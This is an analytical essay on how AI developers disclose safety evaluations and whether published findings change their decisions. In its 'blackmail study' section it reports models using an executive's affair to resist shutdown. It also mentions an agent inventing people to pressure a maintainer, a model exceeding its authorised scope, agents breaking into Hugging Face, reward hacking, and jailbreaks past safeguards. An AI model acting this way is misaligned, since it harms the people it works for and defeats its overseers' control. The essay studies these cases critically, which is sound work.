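*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card states who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also covers the evaluation's justifications, assumptions and limitations.

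Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. The average score was 0.86. Scores were lower for access and resources (0.35) and for how the developer chose and paid the evaluators (0.15). Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

Most surprisingly, all seven reports in the sample by the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute scored 0 for disclosing how the evaluator was chosen and paid. Readers value these reports largely because the evaluators are independent, but the reports didn't include the information needed to judge that independence. Some evaluators disclose it elsewhere, as METR does for payment, but readers shouldn't have to search for it.

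In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) doubt that more forms will solve the problem, because developers have not widely adopted earlier ones. Their system automatically gathers information from existing databases and shows it next to each result. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results, most of which concern general ability.

They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or maximum answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

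The first figure may overstate the problem, since a setting missing from the databases could still be in the original report. The last figure suggests that a score from a single source deserves less trust than it usually gets, although benchmarks run by several testers may not be typical.

Evaluation Cards would spread more easily than STREAM because they require little from developers, but software can't recover a detail that nobody published. It is reasonable to ask developers to complete STREAM's template for the few tests that support a release decision. The template is three pages long, and many of its answers are a single number or sentence, so it would add little to the length of a typical system card.

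### Reasons to withhold

The strongest reason to withhold information is that it would help someone cause harm. A set of questions and answers about making a weapon is partly a manual, and attackers could copy the prompts from a full account of successful jailbreaks. The Canadian guidance recommends keeping such material from the public but describing how the evaluator created and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples. A public report can also give the number of attacks, the success rate and the hours of work involved, because these figures don't reveal how to repeat the attacks.

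Contamination is a reason to keep even harmless test questions private. The guidance suggests releasing only part of the set. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data. Evaluators disagree about how much to hold back. The guidance favours holding back a large share, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar training material.

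Companies also withhold trade secrets, which are not on the guidance's list. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that an evaluator with deep access could learn details of a model's design or carry know-how from one company to another. But it argues that companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and rooms where evaluators read documents on site.

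Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to publish a training method, but a weak reason to withhold it from an evaluator bound by confidentiality rules. It is an even weaker reason to omit the number of test questions or the margin of error, which reveal almost nothing about how the company built the model.

### Who should see what

Layered disclosure gives different readers different levels of detail. The Canadian guidance describes three layers. The public receives enough to understand and assess the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need everything, including the exact vulnerabilities, so it can fix them.

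For a jailbreak test, the public might learn that testers broke the safeguards in 12 of 400 attempts and that the successful attempts involved chemistry. A government institute could receive a description of the techniques and check the scoring. The developer would get the full transcripts.

When a developer withholds details of an evaluation, the public has to trust that those details support the published claim. McCaslin and colleagues propose an attestation, in which an independent body reads the withheld details and the developer prints its statement in the model report. The statement should be specific, such as "We read all 400 transcripts and agree with the scoring," because a reader can't tell from "we reviewed the evaluation" what the body checked or whether it agreed.

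The terms for redaction matter as much as the redactions themselves. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that after METR and Redwood Research reviewed the system in mid-2026, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the public got only a broad summary with possible redactions that the reviewers could not independently disclose.

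METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, gave readers more information about its redactions. It stated that, except where noted, the developers had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers couldn't see the redacted text, but they could tell from this statement whether it was important to those conclusions.

In November 2026, Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI to carry out a four-month assessment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the detailed terms they negotiated. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest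 to it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

These terms prevent some of the worst uses of redaction, but they don't help with information that the evaluator never sees. An evaluator can explain how a redaction weakens a report, but it may not know that a document it was never shown exists. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property, and can choose which staff Apollo talks to.

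The other agreements have different limits. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience for this work, though Goodfire will publish some findings. That arrangement may improve the models, but it gives outsiders less assurance than a full public report would.

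### How much developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It could match a specific safety result to 31 of the models (3.6%). For nine of those (1.1% of all 857), the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with statements too general to count.

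The percentage is low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted models. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to the model's other sizes and versions. A developer that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest would score one out of eight. The total also includes 116 research models and releases from years when few developers anywhere published safety tests. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their models differently. It also cautions that developers may have run tests they did not publish.

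The timing is harder to excuse. Of the 31 releases with results, 22 had none available by launch day, so customers who adopted those models immediately had no results to consult.

SemiAnalysis could not have matched some Chinese results to a model. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that the research institute CAICT has tested Chinese models and found high risks, but has published most of the results without naming the models. Officials can learn from these results that the risks are common, but the results don't identify which model a customer should avoid.

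SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US developers, and nobody else seems to have published any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for major launches, but a fair comparison with a count that includes every size and version would have to include the smaller and cheaper US models too.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies, which is the nearest substitute for counting how many releases came with a safety result. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broader set of tests. It failed xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The grades also reflect matters such as governance, so they can't replace a count of releases.

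### What the law requires

In December 2026, California had the most direct publication duty in the United States. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of that risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

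A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer might break it by publishing one reassuring test result and withholding four worrying ones.

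New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, its publication duties closely follow California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send a detailed report on each of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

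Neither California's law nor the European code requires the public version to include the number of test cases, the margin of error or a sample question. A developer could comply with both and still omit most of what STREAM recommends.

American rules may change. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at halting state regulation of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* describes the order as relying on federal funding and enforcement. An executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, but Congress can override them. Hashim's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that two members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026, which would override some state AI laws. The bill would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports, and the larger ones to undergo an independent compliance audit every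 year.

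## Checking whether a report's evidence supports its claims

A developer can publish every number the law asks for and still draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support. Readers usually can't rerun the tests, but they can check the reasoning by asking five questions:

1. What exactly does the author claim?
2. Which results does the author offer as evidence?
3. Why should those results lead to that claim?
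4. What result would have led the author to the opposite claim?
5. Who outside the organisation has checked it?

Most reports state a claim and give results, but fewer explain how the results support the claim or name a result that would have reversed the conclusion.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a good claim to practise on because Anthropic gave reasons for it and has since relied on it for other models.

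### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

The claim's meaning depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", and it regards such talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. So the claim is that Opus 5.5 can't replace a rare expert, which is narrower than saying it is no help with novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 while warning that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These judgments are compatible, since a team with its own experts might benefit from a model that couldn't replace any of them.

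Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the CB-2 threshold since the previous report, so a reader comparing "below CB-2" in two cards would need to check that it means the same thing in both.

Anthropic's evidence on Opus 5.5 comes from automated tests and from experts who tried to get dangerous help out of the model. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarises its system cards, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed.

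Anthropic probably relied mostly on the experts' findings. It used two automated tests to evaluate Mythos 5.1 on novel weapons, one of which involves predicting the properties of RNA sequences and designing new ones. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, later scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on the prediction part, though it did poorly at using its predictions for design. Anthropic still rates Haiku well below Mythos 5.1 in this area, so it evidently doesn't treat one high score as decisive.

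But expert panels can be very small. For Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each had a 30% chance of drawing out a dangerous ability that the model had, all three would miss it 34% of the time.

Anthropic links the results to the claim by arguing that a model with these weaknesses can't substitute for scarce expertise. This is reasonable, because a team that lacks an expert needs someone to supply new ideas and catch mistakes, and Opus 5.5 was unreliable at both. The argument is less reassuring about a team that already has some experts, because they could catch many of the model's errors.

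The other link compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. In the card, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The Transparency Hub summary omits "several", which makes the claim stronger, because the card's wording allows that Opus 5.5 may have improved on the other weaknesses.

This comparison is only as reliable as the judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". Mythos 5.1 had made modest gains over Mythos 5, which Anthropic had found a much less clear case than earlier models. Modest gains can add up to a large one even if each model is similar to the one before, so someone has to compare new models with the threshold itself from time to time.

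Anthropic has since extended this chain of reasoning to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It found both less capable than Opus 5.5 and concluded that they were below CB-2 too. It ran only automated tests on Haiku. The reasoning is sound if the judgement about Opus 5.5 is right, but an error in that judgement may carry over to both models.

In July, Anthropic had similarly judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In his review *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepts this kind of reasoning, provided someone has confirmed that the newer model's lower price and higher speed don't change the conclusion. They might change it, since an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts.

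Anthropic is clearer about what would have reversed its conclusion on AI research than on weapons. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from real engineering problems, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Readers can dispute the 85%, but they can see how far below it the model scored. For novel weapons, the list of weaknesses gives a partial answer. A model that overcame all of them would presumably cross the threshold, but readers don't know whether overcoming one or two would be enough. Mowshowitz found a similar gap in the later card for Mythos 5.2.

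Even a developer that has set a threshold may discount the result. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. The second objection is fair, but it would apply equally to a low score, so a developer that discounts a high score for this reason shouldn't be reassured by a low one on the same test.

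Outside checking is the weakest part of the case. Anthropic reports that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about AI research, but cites no such support for its conclusion about novel weapons. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers but doesn't say whether either examined biology. Some of the expert red-teamers may also have been outsiders, but red-teaming provides evidence without checking the conclusions the developer draws from it. An independent reviewer could help fill this gap by examining the unpublished results and stating publicly whether they support Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons.

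The claim is plausible. Anthropic published specific weaknesses that fit it, and Mowshowitz agreed with the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. But readers largely have to trust Anthropic's inference from those weaknesses to its conclusion about the threshold. Anthropic also applied expanded safeguards that restrict biology research with dangerous uses, which reduces the harm if that conclusion is wrong.

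### Stein-Perlman's critique of the 2025 reports

Missing explanations were a bigger problem a year earlier. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track what AI companies do about safety, examined reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main complaint was that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated that the models were safe.

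In its report on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Scores were approaching the maximum on one test, and the model matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. These results seem to suggest that o3 was dangerous, and OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise or what result would have changed its mind.

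Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help with biological weapons and that the smaller Sonnet 4 could not. It mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests the decision depended on. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that could be true even if both models were dangerous.

Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had changed how it used LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. For an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said its version of the benchmark was too saturated to rule out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported that the scores were below the threshold and did not mention the earlier warning.

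He suspected that weak elicitation made many of the scores too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable, but did not explain the difference. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Allowing more attempts can easily produce such a jump, because a model that succeeds 15% of the time will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 73% of the time.

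Stein-Perlman rejected some of what he read, but he thought Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest that its model was not dangerous, even though the company had given no threshold.

### Replies, and what has changed since

Developers have a good reason to keep some of their reasoning private. A full explanation of why a model can't help someone build a weapon would list the steps where it fails, and an attacker could use that list to decide where to look for other help. This justifies withholding technical details, but not the score that would have changed the decision, because knowing that the threshold was 85% on an unpublished test wouldn't help an attacker.

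A developer can also reply that no single score corresponds to real danger. Its staff may have weighed several weak pieces of evidence together, and naming one number afterwards would misrepresent how they decided. This objection is fair, but the staff could still describe a pattern of results that would have worried them. For example, they might say they would have treated the threshold as crossed if half the experts had judged the model's plans workable.

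A company can also stop claiming that its model is safe without protections. If it assumes the model is dangerous, it no longer has to explain why high scores indicate safety. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 when it could not rule out the danger, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes the same approach.

This has removed much of the problem that Stein-Perlman found with o3, but the same problem can arise at higher thresholds, as it does with CB-2. It can also arise with safeguards. OpenAI writes that its protections for GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and a reader should ask how much remaining risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

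The newest cards have closed only part of the gap. Anthropic discloses the most, including reasons for its judgement on weapons and a number for AI research. But in his review of Opus 5, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that it was therefore relying on impressions. OpenAI publishes less, and in *GPT 5.5* he called its card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's.

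Another of his reviews, *Claude Opus 4.5*, criticised Google DeepMind for withholding many results from its report on Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The company has since released Gemini 4 models, so the criticism may be out of date.

### The blackmail study

Alarming reports need the same scrutiny as reassuring ones. The best-known example is Anthropic's May 2025 disclosure that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a made-up scenario. The story spread widely, although the model's system card gave few details. A month later, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a fuller study of 16 models from several developers.

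In the main scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it reads show that the company is changing direction, that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it, and that the executive is having an affair. The model can send emails without anyone's approval, and nobody asks it to threaten anyone. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model used the affair to try to stop the shutdown.

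Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted for them, their rates were 9% and 1%.

The researchers also ran a control version in which the model had no assigned goal, its replacement would share its aims, and the executive wanted to delay the change. Nearly all the models refrained from blackmail. The threat of replacement and the conflict over goals therefore seem to have caused the blackmail. In further versions, either one alone was enough to make some models attempt blackmail.

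This is strong evidence that safety training in 2025 did not reliably stop models from blackmailing someone, at least in a situation like this one. It does not show how often they blackmail people in use, which depends on two quantities:

frequency in use = share of uses that create such a situation × rate of blackmail in that situation

The study measured only how often models made the attempt once they were in the situation, and it tested only a few versions of that situation. Nobody knows how often the situation arises in real use. If it arose once in ten million uses, a rate of 96% would mean about one attempt in every ten million uses. Lynch and colleagues reported that they knew of no such case in real use, and they acknowledged that they had left the models few alternatives and put the important facts close together.

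Readers also can't use the rates to rank the developers. The researchers designed the scenarios by testing Claude models and revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, so the scenarios may be better at eliciting it from Claude than from other models.

To check whether the models attempted blackmail because they thought the scenario was fictional, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to attribute the blackmail to a belief that the scenario was fictional.

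### Scheming and the search for ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises the wider research on scheming and compares it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. It calls for research on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

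The best-known correction came from the psychologist Herbert Terrace, whose team had taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky to sign. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. In 1979 he concluded that Nim had not learned to form sentences. Nim had made the signs, but Terrace had misinterpreted them.

The complaint about anecdotes mostly doesn't apply to the blackmail study, which had many runs, many models and a control. The complaint about human traits applies more, because a reader can easily conclude that Opus 4 wanted to survive. The model may instead have been continuing a story in which an affair, a threat and a deadline all made blackmail a likely next event.

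A model might resort to blackmail because it is following the story or because it is pursuing a goal. A theory would help because these explanations predict different results. If the model is following the story, it should blackmail much less often when the clues are buried among hundreds of dull emails. If it is pursuing a goal, it should usually switch to a harmless method when one would work just as well. Testing these predictions would teach us more than finding another scenario with a high blackmail rate.

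Summerfield and colleagues are right that the explanation matters for predicting what models will do in other situations. But showing that a behaviour can occur is also useful, even if it doesn't show how often it occurs. One well-documented case refutes the claim that safety training always prevents blackmail. A company deciding whether an agent may send email unsupervised has reason to worry whichever explanation is right, because the executive receives the same threat.

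This defence works well for the 2025 study. Many people would have expected models with safety training to refuse, and the researchers could have found that they did. Related evidence has since come from outside fiction. In one AISI test, for example, an agent invented people to pressure a real software maintainer. This makes it harder to dismiss manipulation as something that occurs only in artificial stories, although it happened during an evaluation and was not blackmail.

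The defence gets weaker with each repetition, because once readers know that models can blackmail people, another demonstration adds little unless it involves a new kind of model or a more realistic setting. Researchers can also nearly always get a model to misbehave if they keep revising the scenario. They should therefore report how many versions they tried, just as a developer should report tests with unfavourable results.

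### Phrases that hide uncertainty

Some common phrases in these reports commit their authors to less than readers may think.

"No meaningful uplift" means that the model adds too little help to matter, so the author should state how much help would matter and whom the help is for. For example, the main result of the Active Site trial would justify the phrase for an author who thinks that only a fivefold increase matters, but an author who worries about a doubling could write only that the trial found no clear effect.

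"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence does not exclude the danger. The chance of danger could be 1% or 90%. A company that had run no tests could truthfully write the phrase, so its use in a headline is not evidence that the danger is likely. It can still be a good enough reason to add safeguards, as with Opus 4, because safeguards may be worth having even when the chance of danger is small.

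Four other phrases need similar care.

| Phrase | What it commits the author to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "No indication that" | The author found no sign of the danger | Whether the tests would have revealed it |
| "Consistent with" | The result does not contradict the claim | Whether it fits the opposite claim equally well |
| "We treat the model as" | A decision about which safeguards to apply | Whether the author believes the model has the ability |
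| "Up to 96%" | At least one result was that high | What the other results were |

"Consistent with" is especially easy to misread as "confirms". For example, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of a little under two, but possibly as high as three. That estimate is consistent with a doubling, but also with a smaller speedup.

Authors can be more precise without revealing dangerous information. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives "limited" help to attackers who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and said it was uncertain about this judgment. Readers learn which attackers the claim covers, but they still need to know how much help counts as limited.

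## Whether published findings change what companies and governments do

A sound evaluation reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often companies and governments do. They published the results in November 2026 in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

### What the Belfer Center counted

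The team started with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

The team then excluded most of the findings, keeping only 211 adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

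For each of the 179 findings, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted if it was a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly credited the finding. The team found none for 154 of the findings (86.0%).

Governments did little better. The team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

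Developers will find it hard to dismiss a count based on their own frameworks, because they have already agreed to worry about these dangers. But the count leaves out harms that most frameworks don't cover, such as discrimination. It also excludes anonymous results, because the model must be identifiable. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) mentions one example, the UK institute's 2024 tests of four leading models, which it published without naming the models. A developer that recognised its own model could have fixed the problem without anyone outside knowing.

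The count may also understate responses to recent findings, because a company had little time to act on a report from August 2026 and an agency can take years to write a rule. The findings aren't independent. One new classifier could block a dozen reported jailbreaks, and the company might credit only the evaluator who found the first.

### Silent fixes and inaction

The Belfer Center team concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This doesn't mean that companies ignore 86% of findings. A company might fix a flaw without saying so because it doesn't want to alert attackers, or because its own staff had already found it.

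A little arithmetic shows how much the silence matters. Leaving aside false claims of action:

share with a credited public response = share acted on × share of those actions that the company publicly credits

The left-hand side is 14%. What it implies about action depends on a quantity nobody knows.

| If companies publicly credit | They acted on |
|---|---|
| All of their fixes | 14% of findings |
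| Half | 28% |
| One in five | 70% |
| One in seven | 98% |

So the count doesn't show whether the problems were widely neglected or almost all fixed. Even if almost all were fixed, the situation is unsatisfactory for customers, who have only the last published result to go on and can't tell whether it is out of date.

No developer appears to have replied publicly to the study. The closest equivalent is a set of replies to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which released its own tests on the same day. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan an attack using explosives or one on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or took other protective steps, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours.

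The four developers described their work to strengthen safeguards. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance, and could not support comparisons between platforms. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had refused many requests, and asked which details of the plans had come from the model. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, but nobody had independently verified the results.

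These replies are reasonable, but they leave the question open. A company can describe stronger safeguards in general without having fixed a particular weakness, and a newer model may do better for reasons unrelated to the finding. Developers may also see outside tests mainly as confirmation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them, and to guard against blind spots. A developer that sees outside tests this way may believe it has already dealt with most of what they report.

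Evaluators can look for unannounced fixes by repeating a test some months later, but they need a comparison group because models improve for many reasons. Suppose they have 60 similar jailbreaks, report 30 of them at random, and withhold the rest for two months. If 24 of the reported jailbreaks have stopped working by then, along with 15 of the unreported ones, reporting probably accounts for about 9 of the 24. This method suits only mild flaws, since nobody should withhold a dangerous one for two months. It will also understate the effect of reporting if fixing a reported jailbreak blocks similar unreported ones.

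Retesting the public product also can't show whether the developer changed the model or its safeguards, unless the developer publishes results with and without safeguards for the dates of the original test and the retest.

The most direct evidence that a finding changed what a company does is in its internal records, which might include a dated ticket that an engineer opened about the finding and closed with a fix. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, which could include such records. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors give less access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the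 four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

### Decisions that results plausibly changed

The Belfer study covers only outsiders' findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some of the clearest cases of a result changing a decision come from these internal tests.

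| Decision | Who ran the tests | When results became public | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Mostly Anthropic | At release, after the decision | The safeguards were ready, and caution was good for Anthropic's reputation |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features, September 2026 | OpenAI, with some outside testers | With the decision or after it | The attack on Hugging Face; government pressure |
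| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | After the decision, through the press | Other incidents with OpenAI's agents; commercial reasons |

Opus 4 is the strongest case because it can be compared with the smaller Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day under the same policy. Anthropic gave the stronger protections only to Opus 4, whose test results were more worrying. A company that only wanted to look careful could have protected both. The comparison isn't perfect, since safeguards that block harmless requests may be a bigger drawback on a cheaper, more widely used model. The tests were overwhelmingly Anthropic's own. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on frontier risks in the system card and 2 pages on external evaluations.

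OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The rating is a direct reason for the limits, but OpenAI might have restricted the model whatever its scores, because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. Political pressure may also have contributed. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) mentions reports that the White House had pressed OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model.

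On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Cancelling a planned release is expensive, so this result probably mattered a good deal in the decision, although outsiders can't check the tests or OpenAI's other reasons. OpenAI continued the line with GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best in Gray Swan's reward hacking test. That test measures cheating on tasks rather than exceeding authority, so the score can't show whether OpenAI fixed the original problem.

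In all three cases the company decided before the public saw the results, so publication could not have changed the decision directly. But a company that knows it will have to publish an alarming score may add safeguards to avoid publishing it alongside a release that lacks them. The Belfer study could not detect this effect, because no adverse finding would remain for anyone to respond to.

Governments can also act on results that nobody has published. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) recounts how Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only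 by shutting both down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June.

This response to an outside finding was swift and binding, but it's a poor model for others. It is unclear whether anyone validated the finding, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government was already in a dispute with the company over military use of its models. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, informal negotiation ended the restrictions.

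### Triggers set in advance

A weakness of voluntary decisions is that they depend on whoever runs the company. Hatheway (2026) makes this complaint in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* about Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos because of cyber risks, even though many people saw it as responsible. A safety policy can reduce this discretion by committing the company to a response before anyone has seen the evaluation result.

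Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal form as a pair of thresholds. One is for the danger and the other is for the protection. For example, a policy might read:

- If novices using the model succeed at a set task more than 20% of the time, the safeguards must stop 99% of attacks by expert testers.
- If the safeguards can't do that, the company pauses development or release until they can.

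The numbers are invented, but under a rule like this, anyone who knew the test results could work out what the company had to do and easily see if it did something else.

Real policies are much vaguer. In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could make or veto the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

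The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, was also lead author of the framework behind the criteria. The assessment covers what companies wrote, so a company with a vague policy could still behave well. But strict standards don't fully explain the low scores, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

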